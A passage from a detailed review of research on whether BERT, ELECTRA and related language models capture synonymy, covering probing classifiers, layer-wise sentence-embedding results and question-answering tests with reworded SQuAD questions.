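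A correlation of about 0.5 is also weak evidence about synonyms in particular, because the ratings cover word pairs of all degrees of similarity. A model can rank most of these pairs sensibly and still place a few hundred antonyms too close together.

### ELECTRA's sentence vectors

Neither of these studies included ELECTRA. The closest evidence on its vectors comes from *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?* (Rep, Dukić and Šnajder, 2024), which studied whole sentences. It used semantic textual similarity, a task in which the model scores how close two sentences are in meaning. The model reads each sentence separately. The researchers average its token vectors at a given layer to get a sentence vector, then take the cosine of the two sentence vectors as the model's score.

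Unlike Vulić and colleagues, they fine-tuned the models on sentence pairs that people had rated. They did this for each layer, removing the layers above it, and repeated each run with five random seeds. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 of 12 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
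| BERT-large | 24 of 24 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| ELECTRA-small | 8 of 12 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| ELECTRA-base | 9 of 12 | 78.1 | 66.8 |
| ELECTRA-large | 15 of 24 | 82.8 | 25.8 |
| Generator of ELECTRA-base | 12 of 12 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

BERT's scores rise fairly steadily towards the top layer. ELECTRA-base improves up to layer 9, then drops 11 points over the next three layers, and ELECTRA-large's scores collapse. The table lists the layers with the highest test scores, which slightly overstates ELECTRA's performance. When Rep and colleagues instead chose the layer using separate validation data, they selected layer 3 for ELECTRA-base, which scored 75.3 on the test set, and layer 12 for ELECTRA-large, which scored 80.9.

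Up to layer 7, however, ELECTRA-base's vectors scored higher than BERT-base's at the same depth. So ELECTRA does have the kind of information about meaning that this task needs, but its last few layers make that information harder to use.

The same drop appeared in Korean, German and Spanish versions of ELECTRA and in DeBERTaV3, which has the same pretraining task. It did not appear in networks with random starting weights, so the architecture is probably not the cause. Rep and colleagues attribute the drop to the pretraining task. ELECTRA's generator supports this explanation, because it learned by masked language modelling and scores about the same as BERT-base with only about 33 million parameters. ELECTRA-large's 25.8 may also be partly due to the training settings, which were the same for every model.

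In a further experiment, they trained the models on word pairs with similarity ratings before training them on sentences. This raised ELECTRA-base's score at layer 3 from 75.3 to 76.7 and BERT-base's from 82.7 to 83.8. The gains were similar, so they don't suggest that ELECTRA particularly lacked word-level knowledge. However, the word lists contained only about 4,900 pairs, and 30% of those were held back for validation and testing.

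ELECTRA may still handle reworded questions well despite its top-layer scores. A question-answering model takes the question and the passage as one input, so its layers can compare their words directly without reducing either text to a single vector. ELECTRA-base also beats BERT-base on GLUE, where the models process sentence pairs together in the same way. The top-layer scores matter more for search, where systems usually compute query and document vectors separately.

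### What a trained classifier can find

Cosine similarity gives every dimension of the vectors the same weight. If synonymy shows up in only a few dimensions, differences in topic, grammar or word frequency can outweigh it. For example, Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that average cosines in two causal models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, were almost the same for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words. Yet a classifier they trained on Llama's vectors recognised 98% of antonym pairs.

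A probing classifier, or probe, can learn which dimensions of the word vectors matter for synonymy and ignore the rest. In *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (2022), Jang and colleagues designed a probing test called synonym/antonym recognition. The probe receives a model's top-layer output for two words from ConceptNet and decides whether they are synonyms or antonyms. The test uses 33,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing, with about as many synonym pairs as antonym pairs.

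*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that BERT-large reached 92.5% on this task, where guessing gives 50%. It describes the model as fully fine-tuned, but Jang and colleagues state that they trained only the classifier. It also reports that GPT-Neo, a family of causal models, did far worse when prompted with the same question without further training.

The 92.5% is the best synonym result for a BERT-family model so far, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to BERT. Static vectors did almost as well as BERT after training on the similar "not" or "really" task. The classifier was also trained on 33,000 pairs from one database, so it may have seen many of the test words before.

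### Why training and test words must not overlap

When test words also appear in the training pairs, a classifier can rely on what it learned about single words instead of comparing the two words in a pair. For example, if "animal" appears in the training pairs mostly as a broader term, the classifier can predict "broader term" whenever "animal" appears again.

In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise broader terms from BERT's vectors. It was right more than 90% of the time when it had seen one word of each test pair in training, but less than 60% of the time, close to guessing, when both words were new.

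Besides measuring cosines, Vulić and colleagues trained a neural classifier to sort 10,000 English word pairs from WordNet into synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, parts and unrelated pairs. It scored 0.72 with BERT's best vectors, 0.66 with fastText's and 0.47 with random vectors. Guessing among five equally large classes would score about 0.20. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so the extra 0.27 must come from the pairs themselves, most likely from words that occur in both training and test. BERT's vectors therefore account for only 0.25 of the 0.72. The score also pools all five classes, so it doesn't show how well the classifier did on synonyms.

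Keeping the words in the training and test pairs completely separate stops the classifier from using what it memorized about individual words. To measure how much of the score comes from other sources, such as learning that some relations are more common than others, researchers train a second classifier on random vectors and subtract its score from the first classifier's.

### Synonyms in separate sentences

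Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), whose group also ran the 2024 fill-in-the-blank study, used both remedies in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They asked whether a word's synonyms occupy their own region of the vector space, separate from its antonyms, broader terms and so on.

They used a bilinear probe. If e(w) and e(v) are the vectors of the two words, the probe computes a score for each relation r:

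z(r) = e(w)ᵀ W(r) e(v) = Σ W(r)ᵢⱼ e(w)ᵢ e(v)ⱼ

W(r) is a square grid of weights that the probe learns for that relation. The probe multiplies every dimension i of one vector by every dimension j of the other, weights each product by the matching entry in W(r), and adds up the results. If W(r) had ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, z(r) would be the dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. A bilinear probe can therefore do nearly everything that cosine similarity can, and much more.

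The probe then turns the scores into probabilities, as BERT does for words, and chooses the most probable relation. For a given word w, the boundaries between the relations are flat. If the probe performs well, a few of these flat boundaries can therefore separate w's synonyms from words related to w in other ways.

This probe has about a million weights per relation for ModernBERT-large, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions, and nearly 17 million per relation for Llama 3.1, whose vectors have 4,096. A classifier this large can easily pick up accidental patterns, so the controls are especially important.

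The words came from SemCor, a set of 352 articles in which people had marked the WordNet sense of each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. Cao and colleagues kept only nouns. They took the two words of every pair from different sentences and excluded synonym pairs that were forms of one word, such as "bird" and "birds". This left 1,637 pairs of senses for synonymy, which correspond to nearly 195,000 pairs of word occurrences. They divided the vocabulary into four parts, tested on each part with probes trained without any of its words, and repeated the procedure ten times.

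The score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the pairs that the probe labels as synonyms really are) and recall (how many of the real synonyms it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 minus the score of a probe trained on random vectors. LLaDA is a language model with 8 billion parameters. Like BERT, it learns to fill in masked words, but it generates text by filling them in repeatedly.

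| Relation of the second word to the first | fastText | ModernBERT-large | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Broader term | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Narrower term | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whole | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Part | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

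ModernBERT scores highest on synonyms, but only 0.02 above fastText, a static method from the previous decade. On every other relation except antonymy, ModernBERT and Llama both beat fastText, sometimes scoring twice as high. Context seems to help a model learn that a gym is a kind of building, but it adds almost nothing about synonyms that static vectors don't already capture.

Synonymy should also work in both directions, so Cao and colleagues swapped the two words and ran the probe again. With the three language models, it labelled a pair as synonyms in both orders only 2% to 3% of the time. Subtracting the random-vector score left −0.04 for fastText, −0.02 for ModernBERT, 0.01 for LLaDA and 0.02 for Llama, all close to zero.

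They then tested whether the synonym information came from the word or from its context. They removed the word by masking it, and removed the context by changing the attention weights so that the word drew either on all tokens equally or only on itself. For synonyms, ModernBERT's F1 fell by 0.05 without the word and by 0.06 without the context. LLaDA's fell by 0.03 and 0.06, and Llama's by 0.07 and 0.03. The other relations follow a similar pattern, with ModernBERT and LLaDA depending more on context and Llama more on the word. One passage in the paper's results section states the opposite, but the tables, abstract and conclusion all support this reading. The differences for synonyms are too small to support strong conclusions.

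Cao and colleagues see their results as possible evidence against the distributional hypothesis, since models that learn from contexts alone ought to be especially good at synonyms. The experiment is too limited to support that interpretation. They acknowledge that the probe could only find regions with flat boundaries, and the main results come from the top layer, where Vulić and colleagues found BERT's word-level similarity to be weak.

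The gap between synonyms and broader terms may also have a simpler explanation. Broader terms tend to be general words such as "object" or "animal". If a model's vectors encode how general a word is, the probe can use that even for words it has never seen, and the random-vector control doesn't correct for it. Neither word in a synonym pair need be unusual, so the probe has to compare the two to recognise them as synonyms.

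Model size also complicates the comparison. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto tested nine models in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (2021) and found that masked language models were generally better than causal and static ones at recognising broader terms. Llama did better in this comparison, but it is twenty times the size of ModernBERT.

### Synonyms in the same prompt

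Diera and Scherp's results, published a few months earlier, look much better for synonyms. They tested three causal models, Pythia (70 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). From WordNet, they drew 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated words, and they kept the training and test words separate. They put each pair into a short neutral sentence, such as "The word A relates to B" or "Consider A and B together". For each layer, they averaged the vectors of all the sentence's tokens and trained a separate linear classifier on the averages.

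The table shows the share of test pairs that the classifier labelled correctly at the best layer for each relation. With five classes of equal size, random guessing would score 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 124M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonym | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Broader term | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Narrower term | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

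Even the smallest model is well above chance on synonyms, and Llama gets three out of four right. Diera and Scherp conclude that synonymy is the hardest relation in all three models, but in Llama the margin is very small. At Llama's best layer, synonyms score almost the same as broader terms, and averaged over all layers they score higher (0.72 against 0.66). Antonyms are by far the easiest, so a model that tends to answer "question" when asked for a synonym of "answer" may still represent the two relations differently internally.

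Diera and Scherp also looked for the source of the signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. Single features are meant to be easier to interpret than single dimensions of the vector. For each relation, Diera and Scherp selected the features with the largest weights in a probe, 256 of them for Llama. They added these features to the representations of unrelated word pairs and, in another test, deleted them from the representations of pairs that had the relation.

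In Llama, adding the synonym features increased the share of unrelated pairs that the probe classed as synonyms by 66 percentage points. Deleting them changed the probe's label from correct to incorrect for 24% of synonym pairs, compared with 62% for antonyms. The same number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. The researchers infer that Llama's information about synonyms is spread over many features, so removing some of them does limited damage. In GPT-2, both effects were small for synonyms (2 points for adding the features and 5% for deleting them).

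These interventions use the probe's own weights to select which features to change, and they measure the effect on the probe's output, not on anything Llama writes. They therefore show that the probe relies on a limited set of features, but not whether Llama itself uses those features when it handles synonyms. Diera and Scherp make no claim about Llama's own use of them.

### Why the two results differ

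Both studies include Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the choice of model can't explain why one reports 0.74 for synonyms and the other 0.10. Overlapping vocabulary can't explain it either, because both studies kept the training and test words apart.

Some of the gap comes from scoring. Llama's F1 for synonyms in Cao and colleagues' study is 0.15 before the random-vector score is subtracted. F1 also falls when the relation is rare. Suppose a probe recognises 74% of synonym pairs and wrongly labels 10% of all other pairs as synonyms. Its F1 would be 0.69 if a fifth of the pairs were synonyms, as in Diera and Scherp's data, but 0.49 if about 7.2% were, as in Cao and colleagues' collection. That is a considerable drop, but 0.49 is still far above Llama's 0.15.

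The choice of layer probably explains some more of the difference. Diera and Scherp report the result for the best of Llama's 32 layers, which they chose using the test pairs, and found that the signal is generally strongest around the middle of the network. Cao and colleagues' main results use the last layer. But layer choice can't explain the whole difference either, because Llama's average over all layers in the first study was still 0.72.

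The most important difference is whether the model processes the two words together. Diera and Scherp's prompts put both words in one sentence, so Llama can draw on the first word when it processes the second, and any comparison it makes becomes part of the vectors that the probe receives. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the model processes each word in its own sentence, without any information about the other. The probe has to do all the comparing, and the vectors of synonyms would have to line up even though they come from unrelated texts. The two studies therefore measure different things, and a model may well recognise synonyms that appear side by side without storing them close together.

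With the joint prompts, the probe may partly learn the prompt itself. When Diera and Scherp gave Llama a new sentence, "A occurs with B", average accuracy over all layers and relations fell from 0.72 to 0.47. With the word pair alone, it was 0.55. Accuracy at the best layer fell less, so the information was still present somewhere in the network, but a probe trained on one wording could not always detect it in another.

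The test material also differs, and not always in ways that favour the higher score. Cao and colleagues tested only nouns, each in a real sentence that showed its sense. Diera and Scherp also tested verbs and adjectives, and gave no context to show whether "board", for example, meant a plank or a committee. The lack of context should have made synonyms harder to recognise.

The side-by-side setting is more relevant to reworded questions, because a question-answering encoder reads the question and passage together. The separate-sentence setting is closer to search with precomputed vectors, where a document about groundhogs has to match a query about woodchucks even though the model encodes the two separately. However, the strong side-by-side results come from causal models, and Diera and Scherp point out that encoders may represent these relations differently. GPT-2, which is about the size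 of BERT-base, reached only 0.54 on synonyms, so it would be risky to assume that BERT or ELECTRA would score near Llama's 0.74.

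## ELECTRA and BERT on questions reworded with synonyms

Lin and colleagues reported in 2020 that ELECTRA answers only about 22% of questions correctly when synonyms replace words in them, while BERT answers 63.6% correctly. These scores are weak evidence that ELECTRA is worse than BERT at using synonyms, because they come from different sets of questions and ELECTRA's is so low that a program that left every question unanswered would probably have scored higher. In better documented tests, rewording a question lowers BERT's score by a few points, and by much more only when the new wording points towards a wrong answer.

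### SQuAD 2.0 and its scoring

Both scores come from reworded versions of SQuAD 2.0. In the earlier SQuAD 1.1, the answer to every question is a stretch of words in a Wikipedia paragraph. A model can do well by looking for something of the right type, such as a year or a person, near words that the question and the paragraph share. To make this harder, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer. They asked crowd workers to write questions that were relevant to the paragraph and had a plausible wrong answer in it. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and a careless reader might answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

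Many of these questions are unanswerable because of a single word. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of them and found that 20% used an antonym. In one case, the paragraph says that the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed rainforests to spread, but the question asks whose extinction led to the decline of rainforests. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 therefore learns that an unexpected word in the question may mean there is no answer. In a synonym test, the model has to ignore the unexpected word, because it doesn't change the answer. BERT-family models are poor at separating synonyms from antonyms, so they could easily confuse the two situations.

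The main measure is exact match. For an answerable question, the model gets a point if its answer is identical to a reference answer. For an unanswerable one, it gets a point only if it abstains. A second measure, F1, gives partial credit when the model's answer shares some words with the reference. People scored 86.3% on exact match on the development set, which researchers use to test their models.

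The development set has 11,873 questions, of which 5,945 are unanswerable. A program that always abstains would therefore score 50.1%.

### How Lin and colleagues built QADS

Lin and colleagues worked mainly from the 35 articles in this development set and changed only the questions, not the paragraphs. In each question, they excluded numbers and function words such as "the", checked for proper nouns, and treated the remaining words as candidates for replacement. They then looked up each noun's synonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and example sentences in WordNet.

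Next they had to choose the right sense of each word. They used an enhanced version of the Lesk algorithm, which picks the sense whose dictionary definition best fits the text around the word. For "house" in the question about the Victorian parliament, it should pick the definition that mentions legislative powers, because the paragraph is about a legislative council. But the algorithm was right only 48.7% of the time. Giving it the whole paragraph, not just the question, improved its accuracy by 3%. UKB, a program that follows the links between WordNet's senses, scored between 39% and 54% depending on the subject, so the researchers used the Lesk algorithm in most cases.

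Lin and colleagues generated new questions either by replacing one word with a synonym, such as "direction" with "way" in the question about the Romans and the Rhine, or by replacing all the candidate words at once. The second method is more likely to change a question's meaning, because the small differences between near-synonyms add up over a sentence. They don't report how many questions of each kind QADS contains.

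The sense was wrong about half the time, so many of the generated questions must have been nonsense. The researchers therefore hired native English speakers who had a degree or were studying for one. Each worker received blocks of 2,000 to 2,200 questions, marked whether the synonyms were correct and could add others. They also flagged cases where replacing a single word makes no sense, such as idioms, multi-word names and fixed phrases like "in terms of". Lin and colleagues double-checked 15% to 20% of the work and paid only workers who had done at least 90% of it properly. The finished dataset has more than 5,000 questions.

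This procedure checks synonyms fairly carefully, though it could let through errors in up to a tenth of the items. It is less useful for checking the test as a whole, because the workers judged replacements and did not answer the questions, so QADS has no human score. Lin and colleagues write that people see little difference between QADS and SQuAD 2.0, but they did not measure this.

### ELECTRA's scores

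Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the three sizes of ELECTRA on SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on its development set and on QADS. They then fine-tuned the models further on 80% of QADS and tested them on the remaining 20%. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | QADS | QADS, after further fine-tuning on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 70.1 | 20.3 | 21.32 |
| ELECTRA-base | 83.27 | 22.15 | 25.64 |
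| ELECTRA-large | 87.85 | 22.25 | 25.93 |

The 26% that the paper's abstract gives for ELECTRA-large on QADS is its score after the further fine-tuning. With no training on QADS, the comparable drop is from 87.85% to 22.25%.

Lin and colleagues call these figures accuracy without defining the term, but the SQuAD 2.0 scores are probably exact match. Clark and colleagues reported an exact match of 88.0% for ELECTRA-large. For ELECTRA-base they reported an exact match of 80.5% and an F1 of 83.3, which is so close to Lin and colleagues' 83.27 that the latter could be F1. However, according to ELECTRA's GitHub page, the developers released a different version of the base model, trained with more computation. *Learning to Sample Replacements for ELECTRA Pre-Training* (2021) reports exact-match scores of 68.9% and 82.4% for its reimplementations of the small and base models. All three of Lin and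 colleagues' SQuAD 2.0 scores are therefore plausible as exact match, and the models seem to have worked normally until Lin and colleagues tested them on QADS.

ELECTRA-large has 24 times as many parameters as ELECTRA-small and beats it by 18 points on SQuAD 2.0, but by only 2 points on QADS. If synonyms were what made QADS difficult, size should help more, as it did when Cao and colleagues asked BERT, RoBERTa and Llama to supply synonyms.

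Further fine-tuning on about 4,000 questions of the same kind also helped very little, raising the scores by 1 to 4 points. The test used the remaining 1,000 or so questions, which gives a standard error of more than a point, so ELECTRA-small may not have improved at all. Lin and colleagues infer that ELECTRA lacks some essential mechanism for handling synonyms. But since neither model size nor further training changed the scores much, it could also be that something outside the models kept the scores low.

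### Where BERT's 63.6% comes from

Lin and colleagues cite *Testing QA Systems' ability in Processing Synonym Commonsense Knowledge* (Sigdel, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which two of them co-wrote, for BERT's score. The paper reports that BERT-base's accuracy dropped from 74.98% to 63.24%. The difference between 63.24 and 63.6 has no obvious explanation, but it is too small to matter much.

The difference in questions matters much more. According to the abstract of the earlier paper, BERT was tested on a different dataset from QADS, though Lin and colleagues write as if it had been tested on QADS. The dataset has 11,000 questions with nouns replaced by synonyms, about twice as many questions as QADS. Sigdel and colleagues chose the word senses with their own variant of the Lesk algorithm, which draws on both ConceptNet and WordNet. The abstract doesn't mention any checking by people.

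The 11,000 items may not all be simple rewordings. The abstract refers to "additional distracting sentences or questions" and describes the dataset as following SQuAD 2.0's principles of relevance and plausibility, which Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced for writing unanswerable questions.

If nobody removed the wrong synonyms from BERT's test, it probably contained more of them than ELECTRA's. Yet BERT-base lost 12 points and ELECTRA-base lost 61. Either ELECTRA is far more sensitive to synonyms than BERT, or the tests differed in some way that has little to do with synonyms.

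Lin and colleagues add that about 20% of BERT's correct answers were "lucky hits", which they could identify and remove. They don't explain what makes a hit lucky. Removing these answers would lower BERT's score from 63.6% to about 51%, or to about 44% if Lin and colleagues meant 20 percentage points. BERT would still be far ahead of ELECTRA, but they mention no similar correction to ELECTRA's score. They promised to report the corrected result soon but do not appear to have done so.

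A fair comparison would give both models the same questions, score them by the same rules and report the answerable questions separately. BERT-base and ELECTRA-base would be the obvious pair because they are closely matched. Nobody seems to have run this comparison. QADS does not appear to be publicly available, and there is no sign of a replication or follow-up. The repository of Victoria University in Melbourne lists two citations for Sigdel and colleagues' paper.

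The two published scores can't establish that there is a real gap between the models, though one is still possible. ELECTRA is pretrained to spot words that another network has swapped in, which could conceivably make it more sensitive to replaced words.

### A score below that of never answering

An overall score on SQuAD 2.0 combines two kinds of question. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, A the accuracy on answerable ones and N the accuracy on unanswerable ones, then

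score = (1 − u) × A + u × N

A program that always abstains has A = 0 and N = 1, so it scores u. Lin and colleagues do not report u for QADS. They probably kept SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, since they chose the dataset partly for those questions, which they considered harder than questions generated by rules. If QADS has the same share of unanswerable questions as the development set, always abstaining would score about 50%, more than twice ELECTRA-large's score.

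By the same formula, with u = 0.5 and a score of 0.2225, N can't be higher than 0.445, even if ELECTRA-large got every answerable question wrong. The model must therefore have answered at least 55% of the unanswerable questions. For the original questions, Hugging Face's *ELECTRA_large_discriminator language model fine-tuned on SQuAD2.0* lists an exact match of 84.7% on answerable questions and 89.5% on unanswerable ones, so that version answers only about one unanswerable question in ten.

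Synonyms are unlikely to cause such a change. A model that fails to recognise a synonym should find less support for an answer in the paragraph and so abstain more often. Kwon and colleagues found this pattern in 2019 when they tested BERT-base, BERT-large and an older network, U-Net, on SQuAD 2.0. They measured how many words each question shares with its paragraph, giving more weight to rare words. When the overlap was smaller, the models did worse on answerable questions but better on unanswerable ones. Replacing a question's words while leaving the paragraph unchanged usually reduces the overlap, so it should lower the score on the answerable half and, if anything, raise it on the other. A model that knew no synonyms would score near 50% rather than 22%, because it would still be right to abstain on the unanswerable half.

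ELECTRA should be particularly good at abstaining when a question has no answer. Clark and colleagues compared a version of ELECTRA-large with a BERT of the same size that they had trained with the same amount of computation. ELECTRA's exact-match score was 2.2 points higher on SQuAD 2.0 (86.9% against 84.7%), which includes unanswerable questions, but only 0.7 points higher on SQuAD 1.1, which has none. They suggest that learning to tell original words from plausible replacements may help a model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

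If QADS contains few or no unanswerable questions, always abstaining would score close to zero, and ELECTRA could have reached 22% by abstaining on most of the reworded questions. This failure is more plausible, but it doesn't fit the results after further fine-tuning, because some 4,000 examples, nearly all with answers, should quickly teach a model to stop abstaining. The results are also hard to explain if half the questions are unanswerable, because fine-tuning should then teach the model to score at least the 50% it could get by always abstaining.

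The most likely explanation is therefore a fault in the data or the scoring. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Lin and colleagues' paper doesn't contain enough detail to confirm it. For example, a script might have compared the model's answers with the reference answers to the wrong questions. If half the questions had no answer and the model abstained about half the time, the two would agree by chance on roughly 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the items, and neither model size nor extra training would make much difference. Other explanations are possible, and nothing in the paper points to this one in particular. But until someone examines the questions and the scoring, the 22% score is very weak evidence about ELECTRA's knowledge of synonyms.

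By the same formula, the overall score can make BERT look more robust than it is. If half of Sigdel and colleagues' questions were unanswerable and BERT-base did equally well on those before and after the rewording, its overall drop of 12 points would mean a drop of about 23 points on the answerable questions. If its accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose, the drop on the answerable ones was even larger.

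### Paraphrased questions

A better documented experiment, in Gan and Ng's *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (2019), avoids the problem of abstention by using SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. Gan and Ng tested BERT and two older question-answering networks, DrQA and BiDAF, on the original questions and on paraphrases of them.

Gan and Ng made the paraphrases with a network trained on pairs of similar questions from two websites. The network takes a question and a suggested word or phrase, and rewrites the question to include the suggestion. The suggestions came from PPDB, an automatically built database of millions of paraphrase pairs. For example, one paraphrase replaced "incompatible with" with "inconsistent with" in a question about measures the European Court of Justice cannot uphold. Two people rated each of 3,000 paraphrases,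 and Gan and Ng kept only those that both considered equivalent to the original, with at most one per question. This left 1,062.

For a second, much smaller test, Gan and Ng wrote 56 questions by hand to mislead the models. They found a wrong answer of the right type in the paragraph and reworded the question with words that appear near that answer. For example, one original question asks in what year *Doctor Who* began "being shown in HDTV", and the answer is 2009. The paragraph also states that episodes "have been televised since 1963". When they reworded the question as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model's answer changed to 1963.

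The table shows exact match in per cent.

| Model | Original questions | Paraphrases | Originals of the misleading questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6 | 79.9 | 82.1 | 57.1 |
| DrQA | 67.3 | 65.3 | 71.4 | 39.3 |
| BiDAF | 67.8 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 30.4 |

BERT lost just under 4 points on the ordinary paraphrases, a net 40 questions out of 1,062. BiDAF lost slightly more (4.0 points) and DrQA only about half as much (2.1 points). Pretraining on raw text had made BERT much better at answering questions, but not clearly less sensitive to their phrasing. Some of the changes in its answers look arbitrary. In an example that Gan and Ng give without naming the model, replacing "happening to" with "going on with" in a question about subscriber numbers changed the answer from "flattened" to "growth".

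The misleading questions lowered accuracy much more. BERT got 46 of the 56 originals right, but only 32 of the reworded versions. Not knowing the synonyms can't be the whole reason. A model could know that "televised" means much the same as "shown" and still pick the year next to "televised". So the effect of a synonym depends partly on whether it appears in the paragraph near a wrong answer, which makes the question harder, or near the right one, which makes it easier.

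QADS resembles the first of these tests more than the second, because Lin and colleagues chose synonyms without looking for wrong answers nearby. Models with similar scores on the original questions lost 4 points on one test and 66 on another, which is hard to attribute to a difference in pretraining. BERT still scored 57% even on the questions that Gan and Ng designed to mislead. The comparison is loose, since Gan and Ng's paraphrases often change only a word or two, and a program had filtered out those it scored as too different in meaning, while some QADS questions have several replaced words. Gan and Ng also did not test ELECTRA.

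They then added 25,000 automatically generated paraphrases to the training data. BERT's exact match on the ordinary paraphrases rose from 79.9% to 80.9%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. A separate set of 25,000 paraphrases, built from words in the paragraphs, raised its score on the misleading questions from 57.1% to 69.6%. In both cases, BERT's score on the full development set fell by less than a point. So at least part of BERT's sensitivity to wording comes from the limited variety of questions in fine-tuning, rather than gaps in what it learned from raw text. This makes it more surprising that ELECTRA gained so little from training on QADS.

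Gan and Ng's questions are public, unlike Lin and colleagues', and other researchers have used them. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) reports that its method, which changes how BERT represents words, raised F1 by 1.0 points on the ordinary paraphrases and 4.2 points on the misleading ones. There are only 56 misleading questions, so a gain of 4.2 points is equivalent to little more than two additional correct answers.

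Gan and Ng's paraphrases include changes to phrases and grammar as well as synonyms. Gan and Ng mention a 2018 test that used only synonyms, by Rychalska, Basaj and Biecek, who used a program to find the word in each question that most influenced the model's answer. They replaced that word with a synonym from WordNet or from a model's word vectors, and had people check the result. Some correct answers became wrong, so a single synonym can cause an error. But the test looked for the worst case by replacing the most influential word, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary synonym causes an error.

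### Questions that already differ from the passage

In all these tests, researchers changed the questions. But SQuAD's original questions often use different words from the paragraph, and Kwon and colleagues used this natural variation to study synonyms without creating any new text. For example, one question has "secondary legislative body" where the paragraph has "second main legislative body".

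A 2019 study grouped answerable questions with little word overlap by which models had answered them correctly, then labelled up to 100 questions per group by hand. The answer depended on a synonym in 23% of the questions that all three models got right and in 33% of those that all three got wrong. The share was highest, at 54%, among the 56 questions that only BERT-large answered correctly. A larger model therefore seems to help with synonyms in particular, though the sample is small.

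The 2022 study by Kwon and colleagues is larger. The researchers fine-tuned four models on SQuAD 2.0 and tested them on 1,273 answerable questions with little word overlap. They labelled each question by whether answering it required a synonym, commonsense knowledge, both or neither. Commonsense questions made up 23% of those that BERT-large got right and 49% of those it got wrong. For synonym questions, the shares were almost equal (27% and 31%). Kwon and colleagues conclude that commonsense knowledge is the main remaining difficulty.

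The equal shares show only that the models did about as well on synonym questions as on the whole collection, which includes the difficult commonsense questions, so the synonym questions were not necessarily easy. The shares and question counts in the study imply the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | Neither needed | Synonym needed | Commonsense knowledge needed |
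|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 71 | 83 | 69 | 53 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, version 1 | 75 | 83 | 74 | 60 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, version 2 | 76 | 85 | 76 | 61 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79 | 86 | 80 | 65 |

BERT-large was 14 points less accurate on questions that required a synonym than on those that required neither kind of knowledge. For RoBERTa-large, the gap was only about 6 points. RoBERTa-large also found more synonyms than BERT in the fill-in-the-blank tests. BERT-large still got more than two thirds of the synonym questions right, although Kwon and colleagues had chosen the collection for its low word overlap.

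The gaps do not isolate the effect of synonyms. About 60 questions required both a synonym and commonsense knowledge, which lowers the accuracies in both columns. Synonym questions may also be harder for other reasons, because the study compares different questions rather than two versions of the same one. An advantage is that people wrote these questions without trying to test synonyms, so they contain no odd replacements or words in the wrong sense.

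Kwon and colleagues also tried adding information about how words were related. They found relevant ConceptNet triples for 244 of the questions and inserted them into the text. In a question about UV, for example, they added "which is the same as ultraviolet radiation" because the paragraph uses the longer term. Some triples described opposites or looser connections instead of synonyms. If a model had failed only because it lacked this information, the added clause should have fixed the error.

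Rewording the questions with synonyms rarely corrected a wrong answer. Among the questions that BERT-large had got wrong, exact match rose from zero to 12%, and for the other models it rose to between 14% and 19%. Kwon and colleagues consider this promising because the losses on previously correct questions were smaller in percentage terms. But there were many more of those questions. The percentages imply that BERT-large gained 9 correct answers and lost 11, and that RoBERTa-large gained 9 and lost 18. Both ALBERT models also lost more than they gained.

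In the 2019 study, by contrast, BERT-large answered 56% of the hardest questions after the researchers rewrote them by hand to include the missing knowledge. Free rewriting can bring a question much closer to the paragraph's wording than a fixed clause can, which may explain much of the difference. Although the clauses didn't change the meaning of the text, adding them made the models get between 7% and 14% of their previously correct answers wrong. Some errors in any synonym replacement test may likewise come from the change in the text itself, whether or not the model knows the synonym.

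## Synonym replacement in inference, classification and pronoun tasks

Researchers have also replaced words with synonyms in textual inference, question matching, pronoun problems, factual prompts and text classification. When the synonyms are not chosen to cause errors, BERT-family models keep most of their answers, though they are less stable than people. Programs that search for damaging replacements have cut BERT's accuracy to around 10% in some experiments, but most of the replacements they find are not really synonyms.

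### Inferences that depend on one word

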